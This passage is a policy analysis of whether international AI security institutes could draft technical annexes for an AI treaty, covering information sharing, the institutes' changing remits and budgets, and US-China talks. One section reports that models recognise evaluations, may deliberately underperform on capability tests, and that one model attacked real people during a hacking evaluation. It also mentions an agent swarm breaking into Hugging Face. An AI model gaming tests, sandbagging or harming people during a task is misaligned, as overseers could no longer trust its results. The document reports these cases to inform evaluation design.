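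The exercises also involved little sensitive information. The pilot and the multilingual exercise used models that anyone could download, and most of the questions came from public benchmarks. Results on the most dangerous capabilities are more sensitive. Thurnherr proposes that before the UK or US institute shares something useful with the network, it should check whether the material contains a company's confidential information and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security. She uses these checks to sort information into three groups.

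| Share by default | Decide case by case | Keep from the network for now |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Detailed evaluation methods | Results from unreleased models |
| Evaluation software | Results from released models | Access to unreleased models |
| Definitions of AI incidents | Capability forecasts and early research | Model weights and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

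Institutes have practical reasons to limit what they share with each other. AI companies may stop cooperating with an institute that passes on their secrets, especially if no law requires them to cooperate. A method for drawing out a model's hacking skills is also useful to hackers. Thurnherr thinks two institutes that trust each other might still share some of the most sensitive material.

The British and American institutes had already worked this way in late 2024, when they jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They tested both models before release and published their findings afterward. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, counted the Anthropic test among the first real signs of collaboration between institutes. But it was a collaboration between two governments whose companies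 or offices were directly involved, and the wider network took no part.

Canada's institute favours more openness, at least about methods. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to understand and trust a result. According to the AI Security Institute, it makes an exception for details that could enable misuse, such as test questions about biological weapons or successful jailbreaks. Test questions can also lose their value once public, because developers may end up training models on them.

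A treaty would therefore have to rely on results that most of its parties could not check. The parties could perhaps publish the test method, keep the questions secret and tell one another only whether a model had crossed a threshold. Each would then have to trust the institute that ran the test or send its own people to watch. None of the three exercises tried an arrangement like this.

### Can a test show that a model is safe?

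Some sceptics would say that this work on methods misses the point, because no test can certify that a model is safe. Testers may fail to draw out something the model can do. The model may also behave well only because it recognises a likely test, a possibility that has become harder to dismiss.

In the 2025 agent exercise, agents occasionally suspected that they were being tested. Reviewers noticed at least seven cases among the English tasks. One agent, asked to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number with it, did so and added a reminder to use such simulations responsibly. By December 2026, this suspicion was close to routine. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

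A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic has examined its models' internal workings for signs that this suspicion shaped a real choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), cites these figures and criticizes the company for saying little about whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism seems fair, since an evaluator needs that information to correct for the effect.

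A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave badly. During one of UK AISI's hacking evaluations in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

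So a bad result is still quite informative about a model, but a good result is less informative than it used to be. The sceptics are right that a pass doesn't prove a model is safe, but a treaty doesn't have to treat it as proof. It can require a procedure: run certain tests before release, keep the logs, report the results and take further precautions if the model does badly. International shipping rules already work roughly like this. They require regular surveys of ships without treating a certificate as a guarantee against sinking.

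This reply is reasonable, but it limits what the treaty could say. A clause that allowed companies to release any model that passed would permit releases on weak evidence. A duty triggered by a bad result is much safer, although a model might still avoid it by deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities.

A model that completes an attack on a simulated network has shown that it has the ability, even if it detected the simulation. A test of whether the model would misuse that ability when unobserved is much easier to defeat if the model can detect that it is being tested. The institutes could therefore propose required tests of dangerous capabilities with more confidence than tests of good behaviour. They would also need a quick way to withdraw a test once models had learned to recognise it, which is another reason to keep test protocols out of a treaty's main text.

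## How names, remits and budgets have changed

Someone would have to maintain a treaty's test protocols for many years. Between February 2025 and September 2026, governments renamed the UK institute once, the US institute twice and the network once. Some of the name changes came with new instructions, and the US institute has had to carry out its instructions on a very small budget.

### What each change did

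When the UK government launched UK AISI in November 2023, it said the institute would explore every risk from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and announced that it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. He also gave it a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, to study how AI helps people commit fraud or make images of child sexual abuse. The institute continued to test new models and research loss of control as before.

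The American change went further. In 2023 the Commerce Department wanted its institute to help write standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and turned the institute into CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include guidelines, voluntary testing agreements with companies, and evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not authenticating content. The newer duties include testing rivals' models for backdoors, tracking international competition in AI and representing the US abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In a March presentation,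 NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas, including shaping the international environment in favour of American AI.

In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, and by the end of the month CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This time the duties stayed nearly the same as those Lutnick had set, with "SI" in place of "AI".

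The new vocabulary would slightly complicate treaty drafting. According to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026), a department cable extended the wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but not to legal language. American diplomats could therefore still write "artificial intelligence" into a treaty. Technical drafters would have more terms to translate. For example, NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on CAISI's draft guide to "SI-driven uplift", meaning how much AI improves a person's ability to do something.

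The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after its British and American members had dropped it from theirs. The members' plans in 2024 had included outreach to other countries, but the 2025 announcement was about measurement and evaluation, and the priority was for this science to keep pace with the technology, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*. The narrower name probably made it easier for CAISI, the American member, to stay, since a group that only compares measurements is hard to accuse of regulating American companies.

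Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes plans for the institute to analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models and to work with foreign partners towards common standards. The government had not settled much else by September, and four cities were competing to host the institute. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wanted it to study threats to national security and technological sovereignty and stay out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence favoured a remit that also covered privacy, employment and public services.

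| Body and date | Dropped | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, February 2025 | Bias and freedom of speech | Tests of new models; research on the most serious risks | Criminal misuse |
| CAISI, June 2025 | Authentication of AI-generated content | Voluntary guidelines and testing agreements | Tests of rivals' models; resistance to foreign regulation |
| Network, December 2025 | "Safety" in the name; much of the emphasis on outreach | Joint testing and guidance | A British coordinator |
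| German institute, June 2026 | None (new body) | None (new body) | Analysis of advanced models; work on common standards |
| CAISI, September 2026 | Nothing of substance | All its main duties | A new name |

Every body in the table still evaluates models or plans to, and an annex would need that skill most. The tasks governments dropped concern social harms, which a treaty on dangerous capabilities could leave out anyway. The most important addition for a treaty is CAISI's instruction to resist foreign regulation.

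### Washington on global governance

CAISI's instruction fits American officials' public statements. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Neither the US nor the UK signed the summit's declaration. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He rejected global governance again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

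Taken literally, Kratsios's words at the UN leave some room for a treaty. He objected to control by international bodies, but states can bind themselves to duties that each enforces at home. The administration also does not oppose every binding agreement on dangerous technology. In the same week of September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. But using AI to enforce an existing treaty on another subject is very different from accepting limits on American AI companies.

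At home, the Trump administration has preferred voluntary agreements. When the White House presented an executive order and an industry accord on 29 September 2026, Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Their voluntary commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to make the framework binding.

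CAISI would be a natural choice to check that the companies keep these promises, since it already tests some of their models. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies it has testing agreements with, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the Accord, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so CAISI had no announced role in this.

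The Accord could make a treaty easier to accept if it gets American companies used to outside audits, since a treaty requiring similar audits would then change little for them. For now, though, the administration seems more likely to cite the Accord as proof that no treaty is needed.

### A harder job for a neutral drafter

One reading of these changes is that the network can no longer draft anything neutral. Whoever writes a first draft or an annex needs the trust of other governments. CAISI's official duties now include protecting American companies from foreign rules, and an AI treaty would consist largely of such rules. A delegate from Brazil or India who received a CAISI draft with a high threshold for dangerous capabilities would reasonably wonder whether the threshold reflected the science or CAISI's duty to protect American companies.

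Events at CAISI in 2026 make this worry more serious. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, according to ABC News. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out an executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

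CAISI's official place in government has not changed. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes it as a research unit that reports directly to the NIST director. But two former officials told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics in the story feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry.

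The Associated Press also wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which is slightly overstated. CAISI has since published draft guidance, and its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. But if the pause on reports turns out to cover only American models, other governments will have even more reason to be suspicious.

A good argument against this reading is that CAISI's new duties did not stop the network's ten members from agreeing on methods. All ten, including the EU, which regulates American AI companies, built their July 2026 guidance on a NIST document, a year after CAISI's remit had changed. However, the guidance is voluntary, and CAISI had no foreign regulation to guard against when it helped write it. CAISI would be in a different position if the same text created duties for OpenAI or Google.

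Second, only some of the work calls for neutrality. Delegations openly represent their governments' interests, and CAISI's staff could serve on an American delegation without conflicting with their remit. An adviser has to be accurate and candid about uncertainty, which is less demanding than being neutral, and delegates can ask several institutes the same question. Neutrality is hardest for whoever writes the first draft, because many choices about a treaty's structure favour one side or another and have no technical answer.

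### A better fit for a security treaty

The opposite reading is that the institutes have moved closer to what a treaty would most likely cover. Governments with very different values could still agree that AI should not help anyone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, but they are much less likely to agree on what counts as bias. The UK and the US have dropped questions like bias, which leaves their institutes with a remit quite similar to the scope of a security treaty.

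CAISI has also gained contacts that a treaty of this kind would need. It works with the Departments of Defense and Energy and with the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods. It tests foreign models for hidden backdoors, and a suspicious party to a treaty would want to run similar tests on a rival's model. Elsewhere in the US security establishment, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a White House task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to GovExec. Some people in the Associated Press story thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. A treaty draft that the White House had helped to shape would also at least have a chance of American support.

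Secrecy is a weak point in this reading, because the more an institute's work depends on classified information, the less of it the institute can show to other countries. A treaty on AI and biological weapons would have to define a dangerous level of capability, and the institutes that understood the subject best would be the least free to explain their reasoning to most of the parties.

Both readings are partly right, because the focus on security and the focus on national advantage are separate changes. Washington made both at once, while the British renaming brought a focus on security with much less emphasis on national advantage. A narrow focus on security helps with a treaty because it leaves members fewer things to argue about. An instruction to resist foreign rules makes a treaty harder, especially as the network gets closer to writing duties for companies. That problem lies mostly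 with the United States, which the network can't do without, since most of the companies that a treaty would regulate are American.

Wählisch worries that a new government can redirect an institute whenever it likes. He recommends that Germany protect its institute with stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. A treaty would need similar protection. If it gave a task to a named institute, and the next administration changed the institute's purpose, the other parties would be left with an annex that was no longer maintained for its original purpose. The parties could reduce this risk by giving the task to several institutes together or by reserving the right to choose a replacement.

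### Putting CAISI into law

Congress could make CAISI somewhat harder to redirect by giving it a statute of its own, which it now lacks. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored a bill to do this, H.R. 9363. The House science committee advanced it on 25 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026) by a unanimous vote (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

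The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, although one line at the end still uses the old name. The director could share information, work and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad. This authority would be a clear legal basis for advising on a treaty or helping with an annex, but it would not cover institutes in countries that US law treats as foreign adversaries. The director would have no power to make or enforce rules.

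A less noticeable clause in the bill could cause more trouble for a treaty. It would bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a company's related activities using information that the company gave the centre. Suppose a treaty required extra safeguards for any model that scored above a threshold, and CAISI measured the score using access the company had provided voluntarily. The company could argue that the government may not use the result against it. Congress could fix this in the law implementing the treaty if it noticed the conflict.

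The clause also has a sensible purpose. Companies give CAISI access to unreleased models voluntarily, and they would probably share less if each disclosure could lead to a new obligation. Wählisch describes the same dependence in the UK, where the institute risks losing access to models if it criticises the companies too harshly. A treaty that made testing compulsory would remove this dependence, but an institute used to cooperation would then have to learn to work with companies that resent it.

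The bill would expire five years after enactment, whereas the mercury treaty took eight and a half years to go from mandate to entry into force.

### CAISI's budget

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion. It told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and up to $10 million of new AI work was to go through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. CAISI had received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop.

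The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies, lent another $10 million to cover fiscal 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, splits the loan between the two years and arrives at a total of about $15 million for 2026. IFP also estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks the administration gave it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan. The table compares these estimates with politicians' proposals.

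| Amount per year | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Maximum appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same, with half of the loan |
| $20 million | Authorisation in H.R. 9363, fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited centre |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre |
| Close to $100 million | Obernolte's view of the real need |

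IFP based its estimates on staff numbers. It asked people at leading evaluation organisations what the tasks involve, compared their answers with staffing at UK AISI and similar bodies, and assumed that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including $195,200 in salary. It then added support staff, computing and outside contracts. The full version allots about $10 million a year to sharing results, international standards and work with industry. The limited version could afford only a small team for international standards bodies and would struggle to engage with foreign partners. This hurts the prospects of a treaty, because work with other countries is among the first things an underfunded CAISI would cut.

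IFP is also campaigning for a larger CAISI. In April 2026 it was one of 26 organisations that asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and CAISI, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). IFP's figures are still plausible, because Obernolte named an even higher one and has no obvious reason to inflate the cost of his own bill. He proposed an amendment to raise the bill's funding from $20 million to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right amount. At a hearing in July, Kratsios told him that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", mainly to compete with private employers for testers.

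IFP looks too optimistic in assuming that tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, so that their builders can move on to other work. UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks lasted only about a year before a model could pass most of them. If that pace continues, an institute that maintains a treaty's test methods will have to keep its test builders for as long as the treaty lasts.

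CAISI's actual budget for fiscal 2027 depends on the appropriations committees, because an authorisation like the one in H.R. 9363 permits spending but does not provide the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing funding bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The president's $27 million consists of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of new models and more work on Chinese ones. The House committee adopted its bill by 32 votes to 28, according to the University of Washington. The bill contains $725 million for NIST's research, a cut of $119 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. CAISI might therefore get a bigger share of a smaller NIST budget. NIST's leaders could protect CAISI's funding, because they can move a good deal of research money around.

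### Other institutes

UK AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. The Associated Press put CAISI's appropriation at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, although the leading AI companies are mostly American. IFP calculated that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK as a share of total government spending.

The other members work on a smaller scale. The Canadian government announced C$50 million over five years for its institute in 2024, or about C$10 million a year. Australia's government set aside A$29.9 million in 2025 to establish one. Singapore's government put S$50 million into the Digital Trust Centre in 2022, before the centre became the country's AI safety institute, so the money also pays for other research. The EU AI Office has more than 125 staff, but many of them enforce the EU's AI law or promote the use of AI.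 These figures are only roughly comparable because they cover different periods and kinds of work, but they help explain why the UK and Singapore ran most of the joint tests and why some members ran none.

The network has no pooled fund, and each government pays for its own staff, travel and computing. The closest it has come to one was at its launch in November 2024, when members and private foundations promised more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, but each donor kept control of its own share. Some members have combined money without involving the whole network. In July 2025 the British and Canadian institutes and several private partners put together £15 million for the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under human control.

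### The price of a drafting task

No government has published a budget for drafting an AI treaty through the network, but existing figures allow a rough estimate. If the ten members took three years to write a set of technical annexes, each might assign two full-time technical experts, supported by a central team of two treaty lawyers, an editor and an organiser. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per person per year, these 24 people would cost $8.4 million a year, or about $25 million in total.

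Three years of meetings would add less than €700,000, at the rate the Council of Europe planned for its AI committee in 2023. The whole task would then cost roughly $26 million, as much as IFP thinks a limited CAISI needs for a single year. Unless the drafters had to run many new tests on expensive models, the true cost would probably be lower, because most of the institutes pay less than American federal rates.

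Advising would be far cheaper. If each member lent one expert to the negotiators for a quarter of the year, this would cost less than $1 million a year at the same rates. The cost of maintaining annexes is harder to estimate because the work has no end date. Even half the drafting team would cost $4.2 million a year for as long as the treaty remained in force, and the members would have to agree on who pays.

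Ten governments can easily afford these sums, but they may find it harder to spare the people. Two experts would cost only about 7% of CAISI's appropriation, but the best candidates would be the people who test new models before release, and CAISI has few of them. In September 2026 none of its six teams was hiring. H.R. 9363 would help by letting the government appoint up to 15 specialists at salaries as high as the vice president's, but AI companies can still pay more. Losing two people would be even harder for an institute with only a handful of technical staff. Smaller members might prefer to send one person part-time and comment on what the British, Singaporean and American staff had written, much as they did in the joint tests.

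## China's absence and the narrow membership

Even a well-funded drafting team from the network would include nobody from China, whose companies make the strongest AI models outside the United States. Most other countries would have nobody on it either. Both gaps would make the network's text harder for outsiders to accept. China's absence is more serious, because the US government is unlikely to accept limits on American companies that their main rivals can ignore.

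### Why China is outside

The network's founding documents don't explain China's absence, but the order of events accounts for much of it. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, invited China to the Bletchley summit despite objections from his predecessor Liz Truss. He argued that a serious strategy on AI had to involve all the leading AI powers. China sent a vice-minister and backed the declaration, but the hosts left it out of the smaller leaders' meeting on the second day, and the network grew out of that group. In Seoul the following May, Chinese officials attended a session for ministers but not the leaders' session that endorsed the plan for a network.

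Shortly before the network's launch, three researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024). They expected the US and its allies to be reluctant to include the Chinese government, mainly because of American concerns that China would misuse AI. But they favoured partial inclusion, since China is a major developer and had shown some willingness to cooperate on safety. American officials did not oppose all contact with China. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had hinted that she might invite Chinese scientists to the launch in San Francisco.

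A more mundane obstacle in 2024 was that China had no national institute to send. In February 2025, a group of Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association during the Paris AI summit and presented it as China's counterpart to the institutes abroad. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry. The association has official backing but is a coalition of existing bodies, not a government office like UK AISI. Its main job at the start was to represent China in international AI safety discussions, but it has no authority to commit the Chinese government to anything.

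The association's testing expertise is in its member organizations. CAICT evaluates models on its own platform, Fangsheng. The Shanghai AI Lab built OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that covers risks including help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. If the network wanted a Chinese partner that could rerun one of its tests, it would have to work with bodies like these, and the association could introduce them.

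### Washington and Beijing talk without the network

The American and Chinese governments have meanwhile started to discuss AI directly again. In May 2024, American security officials and diplomats met Chinese diplomats in Geneva for a single round of talks, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Donald Trump, economic officials have led the talks.

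Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). A Fudan University commentary (2026) still credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

The next step came in New York on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side in talks with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, is mostly about trade and mentions AI only in one sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times'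 *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They planned the next round of the dialogue for November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Bessent had already said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks (ifeng, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026).

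In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The network's members do almost exactly this with one another. China's public summary of the plans did not mention testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

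Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more coordination against safety risks and says AI should always remain under human control.

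None of these accounts mentions an exchange of testing practices or a separate session of the AI dialogue. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as planned for that month. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work. The two governments have begun to talk about AI safety, but at the end of November the technical exchange that a treaty would need was still something Bessent expected.

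The two sides' public statements overlap less than the announcements suggest.

| Subject | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence, which the White House says both sides agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Testing before release | An exchange of practices expected | Not mentioned |
| Human control | No major military operation without a human | AI always under human control |
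| Wider governance | Dialogue must not become global governance | More international cooperation on governance |

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that within days of the September announcement, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated Washington's objection to global governance. The administration probably wants little more than a bilateral exchange of test methods at the moment.

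### What the bilateral talks change

The officials who have appeared in public come from the US Treasury, the Trade Representative's office, He Lifeng's team and the Chinese commerce ministry. CAISI and CAICT may well advise them, but neither has an announced role. The other nine members of the network are not represented. If the US and China agreed on how to test a model for hacking ability, the British and Singaporean institutes, which have done most of the network's work on methods, would learn only what either government chose to share.

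The economic setting of the AI talks is also a weakness. Bessent and He spend most of their time on tariffs and farm purchases, and a quarrel over those could easily stop the AI talks too. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. In September, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. China denied the accusation. Neither dispute ended the dialogue, which is mildly encouraging.

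The incident channel has a modest purpose, but it may help a future treaty more than that suggests because it needs definitions to work well. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report. One candidate is the July 2026 attack in which a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The US and China would have to decide whether such an event requires a warning if it happens entirely within one country, how soon the warning should come, and what it should contain.

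Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that a channel like this doesn't require strategic trust, only that both countries accept that they are vulnerable. He would start with named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents. Earlier hotlines have a poor record, though. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

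Chinese commentators have suggested a similar agenda. People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The account's article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three possible topics: a shared classification of AI risks, rules on reporting incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries in discussions of AI. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, suggests turning next to what developers must do before they release a system.

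A technical annex typically contains risk classes, reporting deadlines and pre-release duties. The network already has guidance on evaluation that ten governments' institutes accept, and Thurnherr included definitions of AI incidents among the things institutes can share by default. CAISI could therefore take the network's text into the bilateral talks as a starting point. It would need Washington's permission, and the Chinese side would have to be willing to work from a document that began as an American one.

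### Would China accept a text written without it?

The case against a draft from the network is that China has objected for years to small groups that write rules for everyone else. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese foreign ministry published in October 2023, the government defended every country's equal right to develop AI, opposed exclusive groups drawn along ideological lines and supported governance work through the UN. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, also called for international cooperation in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026).

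The network probably looks much like such a group to Beijing. Most of its members are American allies, and CAISI tests Chinese models for backdoors and tracks China's progress. China has also objected to measures that could keep it from catching up with the US. A treaty that stopped all companies from building more capable models would leave Chinese models in second place. If a group without a Chinese member had chosen the stopping point, Chinese negotiators would assume it was chosen to keep China behind.

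But how much China's absence matters depends largely on what the treaty requires. China's 2023 initiative also supported testing and assessment based on levels of risk, and Chinese rules already require many providers of generative AI to complete a security assessment before they offer a service to the public. A duty to test powerful models before release would therefore be a smaller change for China than a limit on development. Chinese officials might accept other countries' methods for testing whether models can help with hacking or biological weapons, provided they could check and change those methods. They would be much less likely to accept a threshold at which companies had to stop development.

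#### Joining later

China has joined treaties that other countries wrote. It denounced the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory during the negotiations in the 1960s, but joined in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. The terms did suit China, since the treaty recognised any country that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. China also stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals at first. It joined in 1991, a year after the parties agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay to phase the chemicals out.

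A less hopeful precedent is the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which European governments negotiated with the US, Canada, Japan and South Africa. Dozens of countries outside Europe have joined it, but China and Russia have not. Russia, with China's support, pressed instead for a new convention at the UN. The General Assembly adopted one in December 2024, and China signed it in October 2025.

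The cybercrime case seems the closest to the network's situation, because much the same countries did the drafting and the subject was also technical and tied to national security. It suggests that China could respond to a finished treaty by backing a competing one. In July 2025 the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which might produce such a text. China could still join the network's treaty later if it offered something China wants, as the Montreal Protocol eventually did. But AI changes so fast that a delay of even four years, let alone 24, would defeat much of the treaty's purpose.

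#### Observer seats

Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed three levels of membership as a compromise. Core members would be countries with an established institute. They would vote, lead working groups and see all shared material. Associate members would join working groups and see some of the material, but not vote. This level was meant for countries whose safety work is just starting, though it could also suit a country that core members hesitate to work with closely. Observers, which could be universities, companies or individuals, would take part only in particular projects.

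Under this plan, China could have been an associate member, or Chinese institutions could have joined as observers without the government. The IAPS researchers suggested candidates including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Lab and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, as well as individuals such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. They thought projects with a fixed end date would suit Chinese participants best, because a failed collaboration would end when the project did.

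Observer seats would improve the network's technical work at little risk, at least in tests of public models. Chinese researchers could, for example, help find out why judge models and human reviewers disagreed about answers in Mandarin. Chinese observers could also warn the drafters early about terms their government would never accept.

Observer seats are much weaker as a way to win China's consent. An observer from Tsinghua can't speak for the government, and a government that objects to exclusive groups may not welcome a nonvoting place in one. It might tell Chinese institutions to decline. The seats would also be difficult for the United States, because H.R. 9363, the bill on CAISI, excludes China and other foreign adversaries from the cooperation it authorizes. CAISI might still attend a meeting that another member hosted, but its lawyers would want to approve the arrangement first.

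#### A joint technical group

A more promising option is a temporary group that belongs to neither side. The network's members and the Chinese government would each name experts and give the group a narrow task, such as developing a way to measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. China would take part as an equal without joining the network. Soviet and Western scientists worked together in a similar way on how to verify a nuclear test ban.

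Such a group could avoid the worst problem of secrecy by starting with models that anyone can download. The best such models are Chinese, including Moonshot AI's Kimi models, and Western companies such as Google and Mistral have released others. An institute in Beijing and one in London could run the same test on the same model files, compare logs and look for the causes of any difference, as the British, American and Singaporean teams did in 2024. The two institutes could then find out whether they can agree on a method without having to ask a company for access to an unreleased model.

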